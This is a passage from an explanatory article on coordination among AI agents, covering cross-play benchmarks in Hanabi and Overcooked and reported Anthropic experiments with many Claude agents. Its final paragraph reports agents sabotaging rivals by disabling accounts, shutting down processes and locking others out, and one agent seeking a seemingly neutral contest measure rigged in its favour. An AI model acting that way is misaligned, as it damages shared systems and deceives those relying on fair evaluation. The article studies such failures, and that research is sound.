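*L*_SP is the ordinary self-play loss, *a*_code is the action the written policy would take after history τ, and λ is 0.2. *L*_CE is 0.69 if the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Like the auxiliary losses in earlier methods, *L*_CE does not change the game's reward. It influences which conventions the network adopts, and the network learns to use them well through billions of steps of self-play.

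The hybrids nearly matched the best methods in cross-play and had the highest scores with both kinds of bot. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot did with a copy of itself, presumably because the network plays better than the bot while still following its conventions.

### Common ground from shared training data

Cross-play means something different for coding agents than for networks trained from scratch. Networks trained from separate seeds start with different random weights, whereas all runs of a coding agent start with the same trained model. That model may already have conventions, like the driving program with a hidden bias towards the left.

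*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses such common ground as "focal points", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for choices that stand out because of shared cues beyond the payoffs. The bright red lever that other-play ignores would be one. Two language models trained on similar text may favor the same choices.

Chirra and colleagues worded the instructions differently for every run so that policies could not rely on identical prompts. They also paired policies written by different models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Overcooked V2 and Yokai environments, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method did in inter-seed cross-play. Policies written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 worked together best.

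Chirra and colleagues also tested what the models knew about the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the test layouts from Overcooked V2 or explain what made each one difficult. The Claude models named all six, but no model could draw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new layouts, on which GPT-6 Astra's policies averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play agents.

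These tests make it unlikely that the models recalled solutions. But models from both companies may still have learned the same general habits from similar text, such as matching the first recipe to the leftmost or topmost place. A model can also use information that it fails to recall when asked. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the contribution of prior knowledge.

In Hanabi, that contribution is probably substantial. Without the written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, compared with 5.19 for level-4 off-belief learning. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed the models on the H-group conventions, the models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recall, but only 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to examples.

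Whether coding agents' reliance on shared knowledge is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison of learning algorithms would try to remove this advantage. But people cooperating with strangers also rely on a common understanding of what actions mean, as Chirra and colleagues point out. Knowledge drawn from human text could help an agent work with humans, but would help less with a partner whose habits came from elsewhere.

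### What cross-play cannot show

In Hanabi, agents with higher inter-seed cross-play scores can also cooperate worse with partners outside the group. High-entropy self-play raised the cross-play score from 15.63 to 24.43, but it averaged a lower score with the AH2AC2 bots than ordinary self-play did. Level-6 off-belief learning scored slightly higher than level 4 in cross-play but almost five points lower with the same bots.

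The bots stand in for people. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the final check on their stand-ins requires humans to play with AI. The Will-Hanabi bot plays by written rules, which people may apply less consistently. Chirra and colleagues ran no games with people and warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans in real settings.

### Claude agents working side by side

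Agents that act directly, rather than writing a policy for a small game, still show large coordination failures. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with many Claude agents working at once, mostly using older models than those in the coding-agent study.

Some failures came from the same similarity between agents that helps in cross-play. When a group of agents started building a computer game together, 18 of 30 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Identical defaults help when agents must match, as in the lever game, but hurt when they must divide up work or share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents trying to submit jobs through a shared queue sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

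In the game-building task, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on shared code for 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 or more changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs because their agents rarely edited one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high completion rate while its agents really shared code.

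Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent.

Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence, whereas Chirra and colleagues attribute success on their benchmarks to more capable models. The tasks help explain this difference, because Chirra and colleagues gave their models fixed rules, a few players, time to run tests, and an explicit warning about unfamiliar partners. Anthropic found that its models understood in the abstract that other agents have their own incentives, but did not reliably act on this without prompting.

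The players in Chirra and colleagues' games also shared a reward. In Anthropic's most hostile experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not at first know about one another. They began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though some of these truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest, and the one writing in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language.
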